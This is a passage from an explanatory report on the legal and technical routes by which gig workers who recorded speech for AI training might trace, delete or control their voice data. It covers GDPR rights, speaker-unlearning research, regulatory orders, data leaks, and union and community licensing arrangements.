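Normally, one national regulator takes the lead against a company that operates across the EU. Scale AI has no main office there, so each worker complained in their own country (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The four authorities could reach different conclusions, and each would have to enforce any fine against a company in San Francisco. noyb gave no date for a decision.

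Access requests seem to fail often. noyb found that companies had ignored or inadequately answered 83.5% of the access requests it reviewed, according to Digital Watch's *NOYB highlights access request failures*. Requests that reach a privacy group may have gone worse than average, so the overall failure rate could be lower. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would also let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. A platform could then argue that a worker who wants evidence for a pay dispute is abusing the right of access.

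### Can software show that a model used someone's recordings?

If the companies refuse to answer, the worker might look for traces of the recordings in the model. A membership test checks whether a particular person was in the training data. It relies on models often responding a little differently to material they have trained on.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on a speech recogniser. The researchers trained one version on 100 speakers and another on 95 of them. They also trained a simple classifier to tell whether a clip came from someone in the training data, based on the numbers inside the recogniser. For the five speakers left out of the second version, they used clips that neither version had trained on, so the test had to detect the person and not a memorised sentence.

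The test scored 60.1% on the version trained on the five speakers and 52.7% on the version that was not. If these scores are the shares of clips that the test flags, and a court starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the worker's recordings are in the training data, one flagged clip would raise that probability to only about 53%. At one middle layer of the network, the scores were about 75% and 52%, so one flagged clip would raise it to about 59%. More clips from the same worker would add evidence, but less than clips from unrelated people would.

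A worker would also need access to the model's internal numbers and would have to know that certain speakers were in its training data. The test is therefore more useful to a regulator or court-appointed expert than to someone who can only use the finished product.

If the voice is synthetic, the worker can ask an expert to compare its speaker embedding with one from their own recordings. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) tested how well this works, using about 63 hours of audio from 1,168 Japanese voice actors.

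Kato built a gallery of about 1,100 of the actors, cloned the voices of 120 of them, and had the software find the closest match for each clone. The software counted a match only if it scored above a threshold, which Kato had set using real recordings. With a widely used embedding model trained mostly on English speech, the software missed the cloned actor in 32% of cases for one cloning system. For 19% of the clones, the best match was the wrong actor, with a score above the threshold.

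Raising the threshold cut false accusations from 19% to 0.3%, but it also cut the share of clones that the software linked to the right actor from 68% to 14%.

The software did even worse with people outside the gallery. It matched roughly half of their clones to an unrelated actor. It did the same with their real recordings about as often, which suggests that the errors come from having many similar voices in the gallery, not from the cloning. It also matched some voices that an AI system had generated from written descriptions to real actors.

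A model trained on Japanese voice actors made far fewer mistakes. It missed 18% of the clones from the same cloning system and flagged an innocent actor in 1.5% of cases. However, it still falsely matched 14% to 18% of the clones of people outside the gallery. Kato concludes that such software can help detect clones but should not trigger penalties without human review.

The worker in the running example has two advantages over these actors. The worker already suspects a particular product, so an expert can compare two voices instead of searching a thousand. Their recordings are also in a plain voice, whereas much of the difficulty came from actors who perform many characters. In one comparison, the software made no identification errors on professional speakers reading neutrally, but that comparison used real speech, and clones can score lower than real recordings of the same person.

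Similarity alone cannot show where a voice came from, as in Greene's case against Google. An access request that reveals who bought the recordings is therefore more useful than software that compares voices.

### Getting the recordings deleted

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. The most relevant are that the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains, that the person has successfully objected to the use, and that the use was unlawful.

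These grounds could help a Neevo worker in Europe, even though the platform tells workers that deleting submitted work would breach their agreement. A contract cannot cancel the right to erasure. The platform can still argue that it needs the recordings to perform the contract. That argument is more convincing while the client's order is open than after the client has received the data. The platform may also keep some records to defend itself against legal claims.

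If the platform relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for selling the recordings, the worker can object under Article 21 of the GDPR, for example because a clone competes with their voice work. The platform must then stop the sales unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. The worker can object even if they had no control over the original terms.

Under Article 19, a company that erases data must tell every recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This notice does not automatically oblige recipients to erase their own copies. The synthesiser company decides separately whether one of the grounds for erasure applies to it, and the worker can complain to a regulator if it refuses.

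Deleting an audio file does not change a model already trained on it. Erasure works best for a named clone that depends on a stored embedding, a reference clip or a version of the model tuned to one person, because the company can delete that component without changing the rest of its software. A general model is harder to change, and the legal duty to change it depends on whether it still contains personal data.

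### How a synthesiser can unlearn a voice

Retraining a model without a worker's recordings removes their influence completely, but it may not protect the worker's voice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, retrained a zero-shot speech synthesiser from scratch without ten of its original speakers. When given clips of those speakers, the retrained model imitated them almost as well as the original had, because a zero-shot model can copy voices it wasn't trained on.

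Speaker unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it can no longer reproduce one person's voice, therefore has to do more than undo the training. Kim and colleagues developed a method for VoiceBox, the synthesiser in that test. Their method teaches it to ignore the voice clip when it comes from a speaker who has opted out:

- The engineers make a copy of the trained model. The original serves as a teacher, and the copy is the one they change.
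- They give the teacher a sentence without any voice clip. It speaks the sentence in a random voice, which differs each time because generation starts from random noise.
- They give the copy the same sentence together with a clip of the person who opted out, and adjust it to produce the teacher's random-voice version.
- They also keep training the copy on its ordinary task with recordings of other speakers, so that it can still imitate them.

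The random voice is meant to stop users from recovering the voice of someone who opted out. If the engineers only trained the model to raise the pitch, a user could lower it again.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, *L* = 0.2 *L*<sub>remain</sub> + 0.8 *L*<sub>forget</sub>. The first measures how badly the copy performs for other speakers, and the second measures how far the copy is from the random voice for people who opted out.

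The method worked well in the original tests, which removed the voices of ten people with about 20 minutes of speech each. Listeners' ratings of how similar the generated speech was to those voices fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also blocked imitation of a person whose recordings were never in the training data.

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) then tried the method on another synthesiser, F5-TTS, with much worse results. The table shows the average similarity between the generated speech and the real speaker, measured by speaker verification software. Similarity should be low for people who opted out and high for everyone else.

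| Synthesiser | People who opted out | Other speakers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBox, original | 0.708 | 0.649 | Kim and colleagues |
| VoiceBox, retrained from scratch without them | 0.687 | 0.643 | Kim and colleagues |
| VoiceBox, after unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | Kim and colleagues |
| F5-TTS, original | 0.657 | 0.678 | Lee and colleagues |
| F5-TTS, after the same unlearning method | 0.510 | 0.549 | Lee and colleagues |
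| F5-TTS, with TruS | 0.477 | 0.678 | Lee and colleagues |

The 0.169 for VoiceBox is about the score you would get by comparing two different people's voices. On F5-TTS, much of the resemblance remained, and the method made the model worse at imitating other voices. The second team was testing a method that competed with its own and may not have found the best settings for it, but a company that adopted the method could have the same problems.

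The second test took 430 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed $0.80 an hour per processor, that would cost about $690, compared with the $18 the worker earned. A company could reduce the cost per person by handling several requests together, and removing ten speakers from VoiceBox worked about as well as removing one. Requests that arrive later would still require another round of removal.

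TruS, a method for blocking a person's voice in a speech synthesiser, needs no retraining and only one clip of the person. It averages the synthesiser's internal activity across clips from 30 other speakers, finds how the blocked voice differs from that average, and subtracts much of the difference as the model generates speech. But TruS doesn't change the model itself, so someone who downloads the model can run it without TruS. The operator also has to recognise when a customer has uploaded a blocked voice, and that check could produce the same missed and mistaken matches that Kato found.

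Both methods require the company to keep or obtain a sample of the voice that its software is supposed to stop imitating, so a worker may have to choose between complete deletion and protection against imitation. The software might also fail to imitate other people with similar voices, a problem that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many unlearning methods also need the rest of the training data. Defined.ai's licence requires buyers to delete all the recordings when the licence ends, so a buyer that complied would be less able to remove one worker's data from its model afterwards. Ren and colleagues' method needs only the recordings that the model is meant to forget, but they tested it on software that detects emotions, not on a speech synthesiser.

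A worker who asks for privacy by having their data removed from a speech recogniser could also end up with software that can no longer recognise their speech. When Ok and colleagues tried two common methods of removal, known as unlearning, the recogniser got more than 99% of the words wrong for the people whose data was to be removed. Their own method avoided this, with an error rate of 9.55%, compared with 8.90% before unlearning.

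### Orders to destroy a model

A regulator can go further and order a company to destroy its model. The best-known U.S. example is the Federal Trade Commission's case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum misled many users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, used some of the photos to develop the technology, and kept photos after people closed their accounts.

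Everalbum's 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the face embeddings it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. It paid no fine. The company had already closed its Ever app and begun selling face recognition under the name Paravision, and it said its latest model used no Ever data. A company that can replace a model before it is ordered to delete it may lose little by complying.

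The FTC imposed similar terms in later cases, including one in 2022 about a weight-loss app for children and one in 2023 about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition. Most of these orders were settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the FTC's power goes.

In the closest American case about voices, the FTC and the Justice Department alleged in 2023 that Amazon had kept children's Alexa voice recordings for too long and had failed to honour some deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop using recordings covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products, including its models. The order did not expressly require Amazon to destroy the speech models it had already trained.

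In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator ordered the tax authority to delete the voiceprints of about five million callers who had not properly consented to a voice identification system. That order did not concern a model that generates speech, and no widely reported order has yet made a company destroy a voice synthesiser because of whose recordings it was trained on.

European regulators could order a company to erase a model trained on the recordings. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models lists erasing part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself among the possible measures, and states that regulators should keep them proportionate. One worker's two hours of recordings out of 20,000 hours would hardly justify erasing a general model that cannot imitate that worker. If the platform had sold all 10,000 workers' recordings without a legal basis, the case for erasing the model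 would be much stronger, because the company would otherwise keep the whole benefit of the breach.

Workers can seek such an order by complaining to a regulator or by suing under a law that allows private claims, as the plaintiffs in the Illinois case against ElevenLabs have done. But an order cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Claiming damages

A European worker can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the person must have suffered some damage from a breach of the regulation, but that the damage does not have to be serious. A well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data can count as damage.

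Compensation may be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control alone, in a case about data that outsiders had harvested from Facebook. That is several times what the worker earned for two hours of reading, but too little to pay for a lawsuit. A worker who could prove a lost job or licence fee might recover much more.

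If the platform and the synthesiser company were both responsible for the same unlawful processing, the worker can claim full compensation from either. The companies must then divide the cost between themselves. This helps the worker when one of them is insolvent, as Lovo was, or has no assets in Europe.

### When recordings leak

Neon's security flaw in September 2025 shows that recordings may have little protection from strangers. TechCrunch reporters examined the data passing between the app and its servers and found that a logged-in user could get the phone numbers, transcripts and recordings of other people's calls. Anyone with the link to a recording could open it.

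Neon took its servers offline after TechCrunch contacted its founder. He told users that the company was adding security, but not that their calls had been exposed. It is not publicly known whether anyone besides the reporters copied the recordings. A user who did not read the news would have had no reason to warn the people they had called.

Mercor, which recruits contractors to train AI for leading developers, suffered a larger breach in 2026. In March it confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected when attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, so some contractors also lost paid projects.

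It is much less certain how much of Mercor's voice data the attackers took. They are widely said to have stolen four terabytes of voice samples from about 40,000 contractors, but the four-terabyte figure appears to come from the hacking group Lapsus$, which used it for everything it was offering, including source code, a database, recorded video interviews and identity documents. If that description is right, voice samples make up only part of the four terabytes. The group also had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

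Four terabytes would hold roughly 35,000 hours of uncompressed speech at the quality typical for speech recognition, or more than 50 minutes for each of 40,000 people. For any one contractor, the total matters less than whether it includes their own interview. A thief who gets an interview stored with a passport has both a voice to clone and its owner's name.

Contractors filed proposed class actions in American federal courts, alleging that Mercor had failed to protect their data. Federal courts require them to show a concrete injury, as in the Clearview case, and not only poor security. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a risk of future harm is generally not enough for damages. Evidence that contractors spent money on protection, or that someone tried to defraud them, would help show an injury.

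In California, people can also claim roughly $100 to $800 each after certain breaches caused by inadequate security, without proving financial loss. The law covers data such as a name stored unencrypted with a passport number. It covers biometric data only if a company generated it by analysing the body and used it to check someone's identity, so a plain recording of an interview may not qualify.

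Mercor's terms contain an arbitration clause, which could prevent the contractors from suing together in court. A private arbitrator would decide each claim, usually with little publicity and almost no right of appeal. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced such clauses, including when they rule out class actions. The contractors can still argue that they never properly accepted the clause, that it does not cover stolen data, or that its terms are too unfair to enforce. A company that did not sign the contract, such as the maker of compromised software, may be unable to rely on it.

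Arbitration can also become expensive for the company. In 2020, a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with more than 5,000 couriers, as its contract required, which meant the company owed about $9.5 million in initial fees. Many companies have since rewritten their clauses so that similar claims are heard in batches. A worker with an $18 job has this leverage only if a law firm organises thousands of others to file claims too.

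A worker cannot recover the recordings through any of these claims. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so Defined.ai's ban on recognisable voices limits its buyers but would not bind someone who stole the files from one of them, or a stranger who downloaded them afterwards. A pass-through term would not bind them either, because it is passed on by contract and the thief took the files without one.

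Some laws still apply because they do not depend on a contract. A company in Europe that trained on stolen recordings would need a legal basis under the GDPR and would struggle to find one. Someone who sold a recognisable clone in Tennessee could be liable under the ELVIS Act. Criminal law also covers hacking and fraud. But the worker would have to find out who had used the recordings, and someone who stole them is unlikely to answer an access request.

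The worker's realistic claim is therefore against the company that lost the data. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data appropriately, to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It also bars them from keeping identifiable data longer than they need it. If the platform had deleted the worker's two hours of recordings once the recogniser was finished, a later intruder could not have taken them from its servers.

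## Which arrangements give workers control over later uses?

A platform that deleted recordings as soon as each project ended would have nothing left to license. A few companies, unions and language communities have tried a compromise in which the recordings stay in use but speakers keep some control over them.

Six questions help compare these arrangements. Does the agreement name the permitted uses? Does permission end on a fixed date? Can a speaker withdraw? Do the limits bind whoever holds the data next? Can anyone check that companies comply? Do speakers earn more when companies reuse their recordings?

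### A union agreement for one voice model

In October 2024, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Ethovox, a start-up run by the voice actor Cissy Jones. Ethovox planned to build a "fully consented" foundational voice model, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Such a model learns from many people's recordings and has no recognisable voice of its own.

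Under SAG-AFTRA's *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement*, Ethovox may use the recordings only for its foundational voice model and must bargain with the union over any other use. The minimum fee is $563 for the first hour and $148 for each further half hour. Two hours of recording, as in the running example, would cost Ethovox $859, plus about $161 in health and pension contributions.

Ethovox may also use old recordings, but only if the performer consents in writing and receives at least the one-hour fee. If the synthesiser company in the running example had signed the same agreement, it would have had to get the worker's written consent first and pay at least $563 for recordings that had earned the worker $18.

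Consent lasts for as long as Ethovox uses the model, and the agreement gives performers no way to withdraw. They have more control over clones of their own voices. *fAIr Voices*, a page by the National Association of Voice Actors, quotes a separate Ethovox contract under which the performer approves each customer and project. Either side can end that contract with 30 days' notice, but licences the performer has already approved continue.

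If Ethovox sells the foundational model, the performers' consent lapses until the buyer takes over Ethovox's duties in writing and SAG-AFTRA accepts the document. The union can refuse for any reason. In the standard form, the buyer makes its promises "expressly for the benefit of" the union and the affected members. A worker who tried to enforce Defined.ai's ban on recognisable voices would have no such wording to rely on.

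Performers also share at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from the model, in proportion to their hours of audio. If the model earned $1 million in a year, they would divide $36,000. Someone who supplied two of 1,000 hours would get $72, but someone who supplied two of 20,000 hours would get $3.60. A revenue share is therefore worth much less to each worker in the large datasets that crowd platforms sell.

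SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Ethovox lets the union check payments but not inspect how Ethovox or its customers use the recordings. Ethovox must report its revenue every quarter and open its unredacted books within 90 days of a request. The union can also demand financial guarantees.

The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. It does not require Ethovox to delete the model or the recordings when the agreement ends. Ethovox may create a model from the recordings only during the term, but performers consented to the model's use, and earn their share, for as long as Ethovox uses it. This probably means that Ethovox could keep selling an existing model after expiry, and would have to keep paying performers, but could not train a new one.

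Public sources do not make clear whether the two sides extended the agreement or whether any performer has received a revenue payment. The agreement's terms are therefore better evidence of what a developer was willing to sign than of what works in practice.

### Payment for each use

ElevenLabs, a speech synthesis company, pays people who offer clones of their own voices in its public library, based on how much text subscribers convert to speech in those voices. An early standard rate was about $0.03 per thousand characters, which is roughly a minute of speech. At that rate, a worker would earn about $18 for ten hours of generated audio.

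Owners can remove their voice from the library, but those who promised subscribers a notice period of up to two years must wait for it to end. They can block some kinds of content but do not approve each script. Owners are paid only when someone uses the clone. A popular voice may bring in a good income, but this arrangement would not compensate a worker whose recordings only helped to train a general model.

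Another SAG-AFTRA agreement, with the audio advertising marketplace Narrativ, gives performers closer control. They set their own price, above a union minimum, and each advertisement that uses their voice requires their consent. Approving each use is practical in advertising, where there may be only one script, but it would be far too slow for a navigation app that generates thousands of new sentences a day.

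Karya, a non-profit organisation in Bengaluru, pays people in India to record speech in their own languages. In 2023 it paid about $5 an hour, many times the local minimum wage, and promised workers further payments whenever it resold their data. If the running example had involved Karya, the worker would have earned something from the sale to the synthesiser company. But a royalty does not let workers block a sale, which is what someone who objected to voice cloning would want.

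### Licences held by a community

In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud in te reo Māori and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a speech recogniser. When the data company Lionbridge offered to buy Māori speech, Te Hiku refused.

Te Hiku releases data and tools under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. It regards itself as the data's guardian, not its owner, and allows only projects that benefit Māori. Common Voice, by contrast, lets anyone use its recordings for any purpose, so it cannot refuse particular uses later.

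Two African projects use similar licences to obtain money or other benefits from data users. Under the Esethu Framework, published in 2025 with a small dataset of isiXhosa speech, commercial users from outside Africa pay a fee, and the income funds further data for the language. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal researchers at the University of Pretoria helped to draft, offers easier terms to users in Africa and other developing regions. Users in wealthier countries must give something back to the communities that supplied the data.

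These licences give control to a community, which may not agree with every speaker. A Māori speaker who objects to a project that Te Hiku approves still depends on Te Hiku to act on the objection. Most gig workers also have no such organisation, because a platform recruits them one by one and may be the only thing they have in common.

A licence is also weaker if a company can lawfully train on public data without accepting the licence. For example, EU copyright law lets companies copy material for data mining if they have lawful access to it and the rights holder has not opted out. Communities therefore have more control if they release data only to users who sign an agreement.

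### A set of photographs that people can leave

The people photographed for Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) were paid, knew the purpose and can withdraw their consent. Sony released the benchmark in November 2025 so that developers could test whether image software works equally well for different groups. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

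Withdrawal from FHIBE is practical because developers use it mainly to test models. If someone withdraws, Sony can remove their photographs from the next release, and a developer can run the test again without them. It is harder to remove a worker's voice from a synthesiser that has been trained on it. FHIBE is also small. Developers have trained image models on millions of photographs collected from the web, and it would cost far more to recruit, inform and pay that many people.

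### German voice actors refuse to work for Netflix

In January 2026, German voice actors began boycotting Netflix over a contract clause that allowed it to train AI on their recordings. They had more bargaining power than most gig workers because German viewers often know a foreign star by one dubbing actor's voice.

The contracts followed an agreement between Netflix and the actors' union BFFS. According to BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), Netflix needs an actor's separate, explicit consent before it uses a replica of their voice in a role outside their contract. It needs the same consent for a synthetic voice made from their recordings, even if the voice resembles nobody. American replica laws do not require consent in that last case. A pass-through term also binds anyone who later obtains rights from the dubbing studio.

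In a different clause, which covers training, actors give any consent Netflix needs to work with powerful AI systems, improve them and use them for its own purposes. The clause sets no end date and offers no payment. According to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026), BFFS said on its website that it left out pay for AI uses because it had no reference points for a fair rate and did not want to commit to a bad one.

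The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), a smaller association of professional voice actors, supported the boycott. It commissioned an opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which found central clauses invalid or unlawful and advised actors not to sign, according to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*. The firm thought the broad training clause could undermine the consent rules for synthetic voices, because Netflix might train a general model under it and then argue that the model's voices did not come from any one actor's recordings. But the agreement states that the training clause leaves those consent rules intact, which answers part of this objection.

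BFFS commissioned a reply from the copyright scholar Artur-Axel Wandtke, who concluded that Spirit Legal had started from incorrect legal premises. Wandtke (2026) reviewed the firm's reasoning and did not set out to assess the Netflix contract as a whole. He also sits on the BFFS advisory board, although the union said he took no part in the negotiations. Neither his opinion nor Spirit Legal's comes from a neutral source.

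The two organisations also disagreed about tactics. BFFS has more than 4,300 members and VDS fewer than 700, according to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*. BFFS warned that actors who refused to sign would lose roles and fees. Netflix told the actors they had misunderstood its plans, and that it would show programmes with German subtitles if they kept refusing.

Netflix replaced some of the German voice actors. *Dispute over AI clause*, from heise online, reports that new actors voiced two of the central characters in an animated *Stranger Things* series. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported in November that *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* also had new German voices because of the dispute. Several other Netflix productions appeared without German audio.

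The actors then turned to regulators. In September, VDS complained to Germany's competition authority and supported separate privacy complaints in Berlin. Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit" (Crofts, 2026, *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training*). The privacy complaints may test whether actors can freely consent to AI training when Netflix makes it a condition of work.

Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, asked Netflix for his personal data. VDS says the answer shows that Netflix had already trained AI on his recordings without his knowledge, according to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026). Netflix said it uses AI lawfully. *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026) reports that Klemm planned to sue by the end of the year. If VDS is right about the answer, this is a good example of how much a data request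 can reveal.

In November, Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher payments for successful productions. The annual fund will rise from €475,000 to €750,000 from January 2027, according to *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026). The most successful series will bring in about €71,000, shared among everyone who dubbed it. Netflix will also contribute to pensions for dubbing work it commissions. But the agreement left the training clause unchanged, and actors who refuse to sign will not benefit from the agreement.

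Netflix had therefore lost familiar voices and some actors had lost their roles, but the boycott had not removed the clause. It is unclear whether the boycott helped BFFS negotiate the higher payments. A group of gig workers would have even more difficulty, since no viewer would notice if a platform replaced them.

The table applies the six questions to the three arrangements with the most detailed terms.

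| Question | Ethovox's foundational model | ElevenLabs' voice library | Netflix and BFFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named uses | One model | Most uses by subscribers | Separate consent for replicas and synthetic voices, but broad consent for training |
| End date | None while Ethovox uses the model | Set by the owner | None for training |
| Withdrawal | No | Yes, after any notice period | Not in the agreement |
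| Limits on later holders | Yes, if Ethovox sells the model | Subscribers must follow the site's rules | Yes |
| Audit | The union can inspect payments | Owners see usage figures from ElevenLabs | None in the AI rules |
| Continuing pay | At least 3.6% of revenue, shared | For each use of the clone | None for training |

### Software that reads the contract

Workers without a union could at least get help finding risky clauses. *Clontract* (Zhou, Hossain and colleagues) describes a tool that uses several AI agents to review voice contracts. One agent looks for vague or risky clauses, another searches for relevant laws and platform policies, a third suggests what to ask for, and a fourth coordinates the work. The tool scores risks from 0 to 100.

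Zhou and colleagues tried the tool on audiobook contracts from Amazon's ACX marketplace. It flagged clauses that allowed voice replication and use in media "now known or later developed", and suggested asking for a time-limited licence (one year, for example) with a right to opt out. The researchers call the tool a proof of concept that has had no large-scale trials. They don't report how often it misses risky clauses or raises false alarms, so a low score is not yet reliable evidence that a contract is safe.

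Even an accurate tool would be of limited use on a recording app, where the worker can only accept the terms or leave. It could help more if a workers' group used it to compare platforms and published the results.

### What control costs

Platforms would have to track each speaker's permissions across every copy of a recording. This is possible on a small scale. Mediartis, which manages casting databases for dubbing studios, emails voice actors when a studio adds them. Actors can then refuse particular uses or ask for deletion. Mediartis told NAVA that it applies these requests within 30 days, and that studios work with the audio on its system without receiving the files. A company training a large model may find remote access slower and more expensive than having its own copy.

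Asking for new consent would also shrink datasets. If a platform asked 10,000 workers to approve speech synthesis and 4,000 refused or didn't answer, a 20,000-hour dataset would shrink to 12,000 hours. The loss may be uneven. If older speakers or those with a particular accent were less likely to agree, the synthesiser would represent them badly. The platform could recruit more people from those groups, at further cost.

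Buyers may also go elsewhere. At Ethovox's minimum fees, recording 10,000 people for two hours each would cost $8.59 million, compared with $180,000 at $18 per person. Few buyers would pay so much more for neutral sentences in English when they can use public audiobooks or Common Voice for free. Te Hiku could turn down a buyer more easily because few other organisations had hundreds of hours of transcribed Māori speech.

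Workers could ask together for better terms, but this may be legally risky for independent contractors in the United States. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that a group of self-employed lawyers broke competition law by jointly refusing court work until the government raised their fees. Employees who bargain through a union have an exemption from that law.

Voluntary pledges avoid this problem but are weaker. Companies that sign NAVA's pledge agree to seek consent, pay fairly and give performers "reasonable control" over synthetic voices. Several signatories do not make synthetic voices, so the pledge requires little of them.

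### Terms that could work on a recording app

Separate consent for synthesis would be the easiest arrangement for platforms to adopt. The app would ask workers separately about recognition, general speech synthesis and voice cloning, and they could refuse the last two and still do the recognition job. For a clone, the app could also ask again for each product, as Narrativ does for each advertisement.

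A pass-through term would need only a few sentences in two contracts. In its contract with workers, the platform would promise to impose their limits on every buyer. Each buyer's licence would then state that workers can enforce those limits themselves. Audiobee, an audiobook producer that signed NAVA's pledge, already forbids clients from using narrators' recordings for AI, so even a small company can write this kind of restriction.

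An end date and a right to withdraw are realistic if they apply to new uses. For example, a worker could permit new training for three years and cancel earlier with 30 days' notice. Once permission ended, the platform could not license the recordings again and buyers could not train new models on them, but existing general models could stay in use. Ethovox's contract for individual voices similarly lets approved licences survive withdrawal. This arrangement would give buyers some certainty and protect workers from the claim for lost profits that Neevo warns about. A named clone should be easier to withdraw.

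A fixed fee for each resale would suit crowd work better than a share of revenue, because nobody would have to calculate how much a future product earned from two hours of speech. If the platform promised each of 10,000 workers $5 every time it licensed the dataset to another buyer, that would add $50,000 to each licence, a cost the buyer would know in advance. The platform could combine small payments to keep transfer fees down.

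Individual workers could hardly audit a buyer, but an outside auditor could compare the platform's sales records with its payments and inspect a sample of buyers' training records. Some of this information exists already, because platforms such as Kled keep detailed records for their customers. Workers would need a say in choosing the auditor, since a firm that depends on the platform for business may be reluctant to report problems.

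SAG-AFTRA's power to reject a buyer of Ethovox's model would be much harder to reproduce, because it requires an organisation that workers trust and that can afford a legal dispute. A platform could create a workers' committee with the same power, but it could also abolish the committee unless the contracts protected it. For most platforms, pressure is more likely to come from buyers. A company worried about a lawsuit in Illinois, for example, has a reason to pay more for recordings whose speakers signed a release that mentions voiceprints and speech synthesis.
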